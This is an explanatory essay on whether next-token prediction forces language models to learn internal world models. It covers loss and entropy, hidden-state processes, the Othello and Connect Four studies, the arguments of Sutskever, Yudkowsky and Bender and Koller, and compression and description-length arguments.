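# Does next-token prediction require an internal world model? The theoretical arguments

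## What does it mean to say that next-token prediction requires a world model?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they can do by predicting what comes next in a text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual continuation, adjusts the model's internal numbers a little, and repeats this over an enormous body of human writing. Training uses only text, but people wrote that text about things that exist or happen, so researchers dispute whether a model can become very good at prediction without forming a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the text and of the rules by which that state changes.

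The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes two camps in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network which predicts the next word accurately across many texts has learned a compressed representation of the world behind them. Critics attribute the same success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "world model" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which they could not tell what the participants were arguing about.

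### Predicting tokens and scoring the predictions

A token is a unit of text, such as a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the fragments "un", "der" and "stand" as examples. A language model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), the context is "The food was", and a model could give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

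Cross-entropy loss measures how good the model's probabilities are. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers the average loss over all positions. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

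The loss cannot reach zero, because writers are not fully predictable. Suppose that in some collection of favourable restaurant reviews only two words ever follow "The food was": "delicious" in 80 per cent of cases and "bland" in the other 20. Four different predictors would then have these average losses at that position:

| Probability given to "delicious" | Average loss (nats) | Amount above the minimum |
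|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

The best possible figure, 0.500, is the entropy of the source: the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. The amount above it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the true distribution *p* and the predicted distribution *q*. In general,

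$$\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains it in terms of coding theory as the average number of extra bits needed to encode a message when the sender uses a code designed for the wrong distribution. An ideal predictor gives the true probabilities after every possible context. The excess loss of any other predictor is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over contexts, so a serious error in a context that occurs once in a million tokens barely changes the excess loss.

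In a larger collection, half of the reviews open with "Loved it" and half with "Hated it". The food is "delicious" in 80 per cent of the reviews with the first opening and 20 per cent of those with the second. A predictor that ignores the opening can do no better than even odds, for a loss of 0.693 nats, while one that uses it can reach 0.500. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the mutual information between the opening and the later word, which is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It would be zero if the two were unrelated and 0.693 if the opening determined the later word.

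The reviewer's opinion of the meal led to both "Loved it" and "delicious." That opinion is a latent cause, a variable that shaped the text without appearing in it. We could say that the better predictor has inferred the opinion, but a rule that merely links "Loved it" to "delicious" has exactly the same loss, and most of the dispute about world models is about this ambiguity.

### A process with a hidden state

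The standard theoretical example of a latent cause is the hidden Markov model, which is cleaner than the example of a reviewer's opinion. It is a process with an unseen state that can change at random, and it emits a visible token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example with three states, which the process visits in a fixed cycle. It emits 0 in the first state, 1 in the second, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability in the third. An observer sees only the digits.

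Suppose the observer knows the cycle but starts watching at an unknown point in it. If the first two digits are 1 1, the second must be the coin toss, so the next digit is 0. If they are 0 1, the coin toss comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If they are 1 0, two cases are equally likely. Either the 0 was the coin toss and the next digit is 0, or the 1 was the coin toss and the next digit is 1.

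So, as Shai and colleagues stress, a predictor of this process must have learned the cycle and must also work out from the digits so far where the process is in it. Even a predictor that knows the mechanism completely still has to work out the current position.

### Why "only the next token" is no limit on the ideal predictor

The digit process shows why the common complaint that language models look just one token ahead is only partly right. After both 0 1 and 1 0, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the predictions at those two moments don't show that the process is in a different situation in each case. The difference appears one step later, since the next digit must be 0 after 0 1 0 and 1 after 1 0 0. An ideal predictor has to be right in those longer contexts too, so it cannot keep treating the two histories alike.

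The general fact is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

In the digit process, the continuation 0 0 has probability ½ × 1 after 0 1, and ½ × 0 after 1 0. The rule also works in reverse. The probability of a token after a context is the total probability of all texts that begin with the context followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the context. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) therefore treats a next-token predictor and a distribution over whole documents as two descriptions of the same object. Exact next-token probabilities capture every regularity in the documents, including those in the plot of a novel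 or the validity of a proof.

For texts of *n* tokens, Cao and Vempala show that *n* times the average loss equals the entropy of the true distribution over whole texts plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the predicted one. A model with zero excess loss per token therefore matches the true distribution over whole texts exactly. Small excesses add up over a long text, so an excess of 0.01 nats per token gives a divergence of 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

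Two technical qualifications apply. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that the equivalence breaks if a predictor gives positive probability to texts that never end. Also, the true conditional probability is undefined after a context that never occurs, so the loss does not constrain the prediction there.

The more important qualification is that the ideal predictor is a mathematical standard, and limits on computation keep even very large models from meeting it. Cao and Vempala consider a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such sentences by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A predictor is given the product first and has to factor it, which computer scientists generally believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. The ideal predictor gets every such sentence right by definition, but no practical network will once the numbers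 get too large.

### State, rules of change, interventions

"World model" has no agreed definition, as Mitchell observes, and its uses differ mainly in how much they require. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) compares three models of the solar system. A chart shows the planets' sizes and distances from the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, also shows where the planets will be next month. Only the third, a simulation of the forces, can show what would happen if someone swapped Jupiter and Mars, because the orrery's gears have the present orbits built into them.

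In the weakest sense, a text predictor has a world model if it represents the current state, such as who has the key or which squares are occupied. A stronger sense also requires it to represent the rules by which the state changes. The strongest adds the effects of interventions, meaning what would follow if someone changed the state in a way that the process itself would not. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions and a function that takes one state to the next. Li and colleagues deliberately require only the state and leave the effects of actions to later work. An experimenter who reads a board position out of a network has shown that the network meets their definition, but not that it could predict the consequences of an arbitrary rearrangement of the pieces.

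Li and colleagues also say that for a network to represent a state internally, a simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to read the state off the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A more powerful function could work out the state by itself. The state should also be harder to read from the raw input than from the activations. To show that the network uses the representation, an experimenter should be able to change the output by changing the representation. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote positive continuations, and at another value it wrote negative ones.

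This standard concerns the predictor's internal workings, so accuracy alone does not meet it. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a table of all move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

### Ideal, near-ideal and trained predictors

Like "world model", "requires" can mean several things. The claim may be about the ideal predictor, in which case it is a mathematical claim about exact probabilities. It may be about every predictor within some small excess loss of the ideal, which is a much stronger claim because a single counterexample refutes it, even a predictor designed for that purpose. Or it may be about trained networks, in which case it concerns what optimisation produces from finite data with a fixed architecture and finite compute, and only experiments can settle it. The second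 claim, if true, would cover the ideal predictor and every trained network with a low enough loss. The first would cover only the ideal predictor, and *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* grants that training cannot be expected to reach the optimum.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A transcript is a string of digits from 1 to 7, one for each move. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal as long as its column has room.

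An ideal predictor of these transcripts must always assign probability zero to a move in a full column. Any two positions with different column counts will eventually differ in which moves they allow, so the predictor must distinguish them. More generally, Vafa and colleagues prove that in any world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model generates exactly the legal sequences if and only if, after every legal sequence, its predictions identify exactly which tokens can legally come next. In this form the claim holds for the state and the rules, at least as far as behaviour goes. The theory of causal states (classes of pasts that imply the same futures) addresses how compactly the predictor must store these distinctions.

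Even perfect prediction of the transcripts doesn't require knowing what would happen under an intervention. The transcripts would be the same whether the disks were loose or glued in place, so they can't show whether pulling out the bottom disk of a column would make the disks above it drop. Ordinary prose contains more information about interventions, because people often write about what happened when somebody interfered with something.

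For near-ideal predictors, the claim fails even for the state. A program that gives each of the seven columns a probability of one seventh at every move encodes nothing about the board. Yet Vafa and colleagues calculate that, with a grid 1,000 rows high, its predictions are valid in more than 99 per cent of all possible positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the program's excess loss is exactly zero until a column fills up, and ln(7/6), about 0.15 nats, on each move with one column full.

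None of this determines what a network will learn from such data. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on move transcripts of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99 per cent of such a network's moves are legal and that its internal activity contains the board state. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven different language models. These networks represent the state to a good approximation, though Li and colleagues add that the original Othello network also relied on various brittle heuristics, and Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello and other tasks were much less coherent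 than their accuracy suggested. The failures are plainer outside games. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which general-purpose transformers predicted a physical system accurately without capturing the physics that governed it.

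## Why would predicting human writing call for knowledge of the world?

The case for world models starts from the fact that text depends on things outside it. A weather report depends on the weather, and a letter of complaint depends on what went wrong and how angry the customer was. So a program that predicts text well would seem to have learned something about the world.

Sutskever gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023. In *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), the transcript of a conversation that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after the launch of GPT-4, he calls text "a projection of the world". A network that learns to predict the next word, he argues, learns about people's hopes, motives and circumstances, and in finer detail as its predictions improve. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the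 next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. As a list of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. The state of the world, including what people think and want, influences what they write.
2. Those influences leave regularities in the text.
3. A network that predicts the next token accurately has captured the regularities.
4. Capturing them well enough requires representing the process that produced them.
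5. So a network that predicts accurately enough represents that process.

Few people would dispute the first three steps. The controversial step is the one from capturing the regularities to representing the process. Sutskever supports it with a claim about compression, which the next section discusses.

Sutskever also gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective announces the culprit on the last page, and the next word is the name. He argues that better predictions of that word go with a better understanding of the book. Suppose there are six suspects. A reader with no idea who did it gives each a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79 nats, while a reader who has solved the case has a loss near zero. But a reader can also improve on one in six without following a single alibi. Someone who knows the genre might rule out the suspect with the obvious motive and favour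 the helpful family friend. That reader knows how novelists tend to choose culprits, which is knowledge of the process behind the text, but the example was meant to require an understanding of the plot.

Sutskever expects the quantity of text to make up for a network's lack of senses. He estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, whereas networks train on trillions. He gives colour as an example of something that text-only networks learn about without seeing it.

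### Predicting a writer and being one

Patel asked Sutskever whether a system that predicts people could ever do more than copy them. Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could extrapolate from ordinary people to an imaginary person with far greater ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued more generally that predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer.

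His first example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. It relies on factoring being harder than multiplying, an asymmetry that Cao and Vempala later used. On the line "8051, 83, 97", a predictor that can't factor 8051 and gives equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes has a loss of about 3 nats on the first factor. If the writer had put the factors first, the predictor would only have needed to multiply. The difficulty depends on the order in which information appears in the text, as well as on the writer's skill.

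Ordinary prose often has the same awkward order. The authors of a scientific paper find out their results by running the experiment, but a predictor has to foresee them from the methods section. A journalist reports an event that nobody could have forecast. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. A pupil who forgets to carry will write 27 + 35 = 52 without effort, but to predict the 52, a reader needs to know how addition works and how this pupil gets it wrong. Yudkowsky's argument, in the same form as Sutskever's, is:

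1. The loss depends on the probability given to what the writer actually wrote, so other text that merely sounds human doesn't count.
2. Writers often get their words by doing something that a reader of the earlier words cannot do, such as choosing the primes or running the experiment.
3. Predicting those words from the context can therefore take abilities that the writer did not need.
4. So a predictor could match every human ability and still have excess loss to remove.

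This is why the difficulty of prediction isn't capped at human level. The loss still can't fall below the entropy of the text given the context, but that limit depends on how much information the context contains, not on how clever people are. The limit differs between Yudkowsky's examples. A product completely determines its prime factors. In another example, he imagines a mind that hears someone make up the words "morvelkainen bloombla ringa", has perhaps read that person's entire social media history, and gives a 20 per cent probability to "mongo" as the next word. If nothing in the history bears on the choice of nonsense syllables, even the ideal predictor will give "mongo" a far lower probability.

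Yudkowsky went on to call it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. A reviewer of the post objected that performance at being a human isn't capped at human level either, because a more intelligent human would be better at it. This objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to reach the minimum loss, which is the only claim Yudkowsky defends in his replies to critics.

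*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more recent version of this argument. Its example is an online transcript of an interview in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. A predictor that could get a novel answer right the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That seems correct, but only for a predictor that succeeds. A network can have a fairly low loss on the transcript by recognising the professor's style and spreading its probability over several plausible answers.

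### What the loss leaves open

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that such models are predictors and that they could eventually become much smarter than people. But he argued that the loss function alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. It might think in order to predict what a human would say, or it might get its results by predicting the steps of a human's reasoning.

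Christiano suggested asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story, then asking it to predict a person thinking step by step about the outcome, and comparing the answers. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people wrote down, which work for the model for the same reasons that they work for people. He expected each method to be better in some ways. A model that predicted perfectly would have almost no use for the human steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models reached that limit, so he regarded the question as empirical.

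The answer affects where to look for a world model. In the detective story, one network might track the alibis internally and name the culprit immediately. Another might need to write out a detective's reasoning about each suspect first. Much of the state of the case would then be in the text, and the network would mainly need to predict how detectives argue.

Christiano also doubted that we can learn much about a model from the difficulty of its task when the model is nowhere near perfect at it. His analogy is a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is enormously hard. But a player who ignores the encrypted move and picks at random wins a third of the games, and we learn nothing about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

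The analogy strengthens the objection that no bounded system can reach perfect loss. Yudkowsky's argument correctly identifies abilities that would lower the loss further, but a network with limited capacity and training can lower it in many other ways, some of which need far less of both than factoring or predicting the results of experiments. The argument doesn't settle whether a particular network has learned those abilities, and the experiments cited in *From Kepler to Newton*, in which transformers predicted a physical system accurately without capturing its physics, are a recent reason not to assume that it has.

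Evidence from current chat models is also hard to interpret, because a world model found in one could have come from later training rather than from prediction. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement points out that developers now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it succeeds at a task. For this reason, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the question of a purely predictive model academic by 2024, though it still matters for the theory.

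### Several worlds behind one text

Even an ideal predictor need not recover everything about the world that produced its text. Let *w* stand for a possible state of the world. The probability of a text is then an average over all the worlds that might have produced it:

$$P(\text{text})=\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{text}\mid w)$$

If two worlds give every text the same probability, no amount of text can distinguish them, and the ideal predictor makes the same predictions in both. For example, the Connect Four transcripts would be the same whether the disks were loose or glued.

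Text sometimes determines a great deal about what it describes. Suppose sentences give the straight-line distances between fifty towns on a flat plain. There are 1,225 pairs of towns, but 97 numbers are enough to fix the layout. A predictor that has inferred the map can therefore fill in distances missing from its training text. Cases like this make Sutskever's argument attractive, but a table of all 1,225 distances would predict just as well as the map. The distances also don't show which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image of the real plain, since rotating or reflecting a map leaves every distance unchanged. The ideal predictor only has to distinguish situations that lead to different text.

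Adding more kinds of text removes many of these ambiguities, but perhaps not all. If there were a mirror-image copy of the Earth, reversed down to its particles and the laws that govern them, its inhabitants would write the same books as we do, word for word, but their word "left" would refer to the side we call right. A reader could not tell from the books which planet they came from.

*How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) raises a different objection to Sutskever, that he confuses the world with people's ideas of it. It argues that tokens come from writers' minds, so a predictor can at best approximate the writers' concepts. This is right about the immediate cause of most text. The ideal predictor of an astronomy book from 1800 must list seven planets, because nobody had discovered Neptune. But the objection goes too far if it means that text carries no information about the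 world. The book listed seven planets because astronomers had seen them, and a published table of instrument readings contains facts that nobody believed before taking the readings. A good predictor has to represent what writers believe, and also the facts wherever they affect the text other than through those beliefs.

### The octopus and the secret number

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate. A language model receives only the form, which is the words themselves.

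In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages without ever seeing life on land, and then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus couldn't give useful advice, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

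The thought experiment combines two problems. The first is that the octopus has little data. It has listened to only two people, who may never have mentioned bears, whereas the internet is full of advice about them. The ideal predictor would by definition give the right probabilities for the friend's reply, so the octopus's failure with the bear shows only how hard it is to get near the ideal from a small sample. The second problem is what connects the word "bear" to bears, and more text of the same kind might not solve that. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), thought it was too early to be sceptical about future models. They did not find it obvious that such models could achieve understanding, but they knew of no definitive reason to rule it out.

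Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from a reply to Bender and Koller about computer code. Programmers write tests that contain assertions, such as a line stating that x equals 3 after the program has set x to 3. They usually expect these assertions to be true, so the code contains clues about what its expressions mean. To favor the learner, Merrill and colleagues let it ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner must build a representation of each expression from finitely many answers. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then use these representations to determine whether two expressions are equal in a context.

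This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string that the oracle marks as equal to it, so "2+2" and "4" get the same representation.

Deciding whether two expressions always have the same value can be impossible if values depend on context. Consider a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. A program sets n to some number and tests whether n is less than M. The learner has to decide whether this test is always true, and can ask an oracle for the result at particular values of n. If M is infinite, the oracle will always answer yes. But the learner must stop asking at some point, and if the largest n it has tried is 1,000, M could also be 1,001. The languages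 with these two values of M agree on every question the learner asked but disagree when n is 1,001.

So the learner faces several worlds that fit all the evidence it has collected. The theorem limits what a learner can be certain of after finitely many questions, but it doesn't limit an ideal predictor. If programmers favour true assertions, an ideal predictor of their code has to favour the true ones for every n, so its probabilities would reveal M. The theorem's standard is also strict, since it allows no errors. If n had an upper limit, the learner could learn everything it needs by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect the added complexity of those languages to make understanding harder.

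### Reading entailment off the probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) show in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that an ideal predictor's probabilities can be used to determine whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every world where the first is true.

They begin with an unrealistically simple speaker, who chooses at random among the sentences he believes. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, each with probability one third, and the only available sentences are "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". At each step the speaker picks a true sentence or stops, with every option equally likely. A text opens with "at least two" followed by "at least one" with probability 1/27, the same probability as "at least two" said twice. "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has probability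 1/27, but "at least one" said twice has probability 13/108, more than three times as high, because a speaker who thinks John has one cat can repeat himself but cannot truthfully go on to "at least two".

According to the theorem, for this kind of speaker, *x* entails *y* if and only if *y* is as likely to follow *x* as *x* is to follow itself. The test requires only the probabilities of texts, not any observation of John or his cats.

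Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The more realistic model is a Gricean speaker, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who tries to be informative without wasting words. The test then becomes

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{P(x\,y)}{P(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{P(y\,y)}{P(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. If *x* already implies *y*, adding *y* tells the listener nothing new, so its probability relative to stopping depends only on the effort of saying it. The same is true of saying *y* twice, which is why the two ratios agree.

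A more general theorem drops the Gricean assumption. It shows that any relation of meaning can be recovered from the ideal predictor's probabilities, provided that for any two candidate meanings, at least one text has a different probability under each. The mirror-image Earth does not meet this condition. The theorem gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be no program that can do it.

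The test's reliability depends heavily on how close a model is to the ideal. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a model built by counting sentences in a corpus would need about 10<sup>10</sup> sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, for the test to be reliable on four-word sentences, and about 10<sup>17</sup> for ten-word sentences. A low loss doesn't guarantee reliability either, because the test uses the probability of saying *y* twice in a row. People do this so rarely that a model can get that probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss.

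In a small simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, a model that predicts each word from the previous two separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance. Its probabilities contained some information about meaning, although it used only surface statistics and had no internal representation of the three worlds.

In 2024, Merrill and a different group of co-authors tried a similar test on neural language models, using natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. They attributed the reversal to redundancy, since people often explain or restate what they have already implied, which a Gricean speaker has no reason to do. The probabilities of real models therefore reflect entailment to some extent, but the 2022 account of how this happens needs a better model of the people who write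 the text.

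## Does compressing text force a model to find its causes?

Sutskever uses compression to argue that a model that predicts text accurately should represent the process that produced it. A file compressor such as gzip shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. Those regularities come from the process that produced the text, so the shortest description of a large body of text should include a description of that process. Good predictors are good compressors, so by this argument they should contain such a description too. The link between prediction and compression is a theorem. The claim about the shortest description is less secure, because it depends on how much text there is, whether the model's own length counts, and how long the model may compute.

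### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a compressor by representing a text as a number between 0 and 1. It divides that range among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities and keeps the actual first token's share. It then divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on.

Suppose a model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.8 and "bland" 0.2, in that order, and the next word is "bland". The range narrows to 0.8–1. If the model then lists "again" first with a probability of 0.25, and that is the next word, the range narrows to 0.8–0.85. The binary digits 11010 pick out the numbers from 0.8125 to 0.84375, which are all within that range, so those five digits can stand for the two words. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the text.

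The final range has a width of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is the text's probability P, and −log₂ P ≈ 4.32. For a text of any length, the code is less than two bits longer than −log₂ P. By the chain rule, −log₂ P is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens, so lowering the cross-entropy loss shortens the file by the same amount.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3 per cent of its size. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), reduced it to 8.3 per cent, though its training data included Wikipedia. Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs to 48.0 per cent and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent, according to the paper's main table; the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4. By either set of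 figures, it beat PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in each sample while compressing it. But neighbouring pixels tend to be similar whatever a photograph shows, so a compressor can save a lot of space without representing the objects in the picture.

These figures leave out the model, which the receiver needs to decompress the text. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, about 140 times as much as the text it compressed. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same text, compressed the text to 17.7 per cent of its original size, counting the network's parameters. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.7 megabytes with a small language model, but the model's weights take up about 500 megabytes.

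### When does a mechanism pay for itself?

The minimum description length principle counts both parts. For data *x*, it selects the model *H* with the smallest total

$$L(H)-\log_2 P(x\mid H)$$

where *L(H)* is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and the second term is the length of the data when coded with that model's predictions.

If a text is full of sums of two numbers from 000 to 999, there are a million possible pairs. Each answer takes 11 bits, because it lies between 0 and 1,998, so a complete table of answers takes 11 million bits, or nearly 1.4 megabytes. A program that adds digit by digit and carries might take 300 bytes. Both predict every answer perfectly, so they have the same loss, but the program is more than four thousand times shorter.

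The program is still a waste of space if the text contains few sums. Suppose a component takes *L* bits to describe and saves an average of *d* bits per token. Over *n* tokens it saves *nd* bits, so it shortens the total only if

$$nd>L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{L}{d}.$$

The addition program saves 11 bits per sum, so it makes up for its own length after about 218 sums. If there is one sum in every 100,000 tokens, that takes about 22 million tokens. Whether the program is shorter than a table also depends on how many different sums the text contains. A table entry for one particular sum takes about 31 bits, 20 to identify the pair and 11 for the answer. If the text keeps repeating the same fifty sums, a table of them takes 1,550 bits, fewer than the program takes.

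This rule gives a reason to prefer the map to the table of distances, which the argument about the ideal predictor did not. For fifty towns, the two predict equally well, but at 10 bits per number the table's 1,225 entries take 12,250 bits. The map's 97 numbers take 970 bits, plus perhaps 2,400 for a program that calculates distances, so the map is much shorter. With five towns, the table would take only 100 bits and would be shorter than the map and its program. The rule gives no reason to prefer the map to its mirror image, however, since they are equally long.

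The detective novel is less favourable to Sutskever. Suppose that the machinery for tracking alibis takes 10 million bits and saves two bits on the culprit's name, once per novel of 100,000 tokens. It would save as many bits as it takes after 500 billion tokens, or five million detective novels. But tracking who was where is also useful in many other texts. If the machinery also saved a thousandth of a bit per token across all kinds of writing, it would reach that point within 10 billion tokens. The compression argument is therefore strongest for general mechanisms that save a little on almost all text.

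Counting 16 bits for every parameter overstates *L* for a real network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a network by recording how it was trained. A "student" network generates candidate training samples from random numbers that the receiver can reproduce, and a "teacher" network selects which ones the student trains on. The code records only these selections, which take few bits when the two networks make similar predictions. For language models with the best balance of size and training data, the code takes about one bit per parameter. At that rate, a network with 70 billion parameters that saved one bit per token over a simpler compressor would offset the length of its own code after 70 billion tokens, and developers train on trillions. Qiu and colleagues also found that, at the same loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones.

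### The machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies. Its memory contains a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. Block used it to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Such a machine could also predict text without a world model.

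No real network could store such a table. If a conversation offered only two sensible choices at each token, there would be about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> conversations of 300 tokens, while Chinchilla's parameters occupy only about 10<sup>12</sup> bits. The table also fails the break-even test, because an entry saves bits only when its exact context occurs, and almost none of these contexts will ever occur. Any predictor of practical size has to treat many different contexts alike, and to predict well it must group them by something they have in common.

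A model can compress text using patterns other than the state of the world the text describes. For example, a rule that favours the helpful family friend as the murderer works for many novels and takes far fewer bits than a system for checking alibis. If the world is small enough, the model may not need a rule at all. Tic-tac-toe has only about 550,000 possible sequences of moves, so the table that Li and colleagues mention would fit on a phone. Counting bits rules out Block's machine as an explanation of language models, but it doesn't rule out the shortcuts between his table and a simulation.

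Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalise long descriptions, so we can't assume that a trained network follows the break-even rule. Prequential coding links training to description length indirectly. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch of text with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it. The sender never has to transmit the trained network, because the receiver has built an identical one. The total length is the sum of the losses during training plus the length of a short training program, so it is small when the network learns from little data. A mechanism adds whatever excess loss accumulates before the network learns it, so a shortcut that training finds early can give a shorter total length than a mechanism that it finds late.

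Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, apply the same accounting to a single prompt. The summed loss of a trained network as it reads examples of a task is the prequential code length of those examples, with the network as the learner. Training on many tasks therefore favours networks that infer simple rules quickly from the context. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a full count must also include the bits needed to describe the learner, since a learner that had memorised one dataset could otherwise encode it in almost no bits.

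### The shortest program of all

If any computer program counts as a description, data can be compressed no further than its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. No program can calculate this length for every string. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a limit, and the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, so we could never prove that a large language model is close to the shortest description of its training data.

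In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a method of prediction. His predictor is a weighted average of every predictor *q* that a computer can run. If the program for *q* is ℓ(*q*) bits long, its weight is 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. The probability of a text *x* is then

$$S(x)=\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x).$$

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

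$$-\log_2 S(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q).$$

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on a text of any length therefore exceeds that of any rival predictor by at most the length of the rival's program. If the rival is the process that produced the text, the average excess loss per token goes to zero as the text grows. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, adds that the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one.

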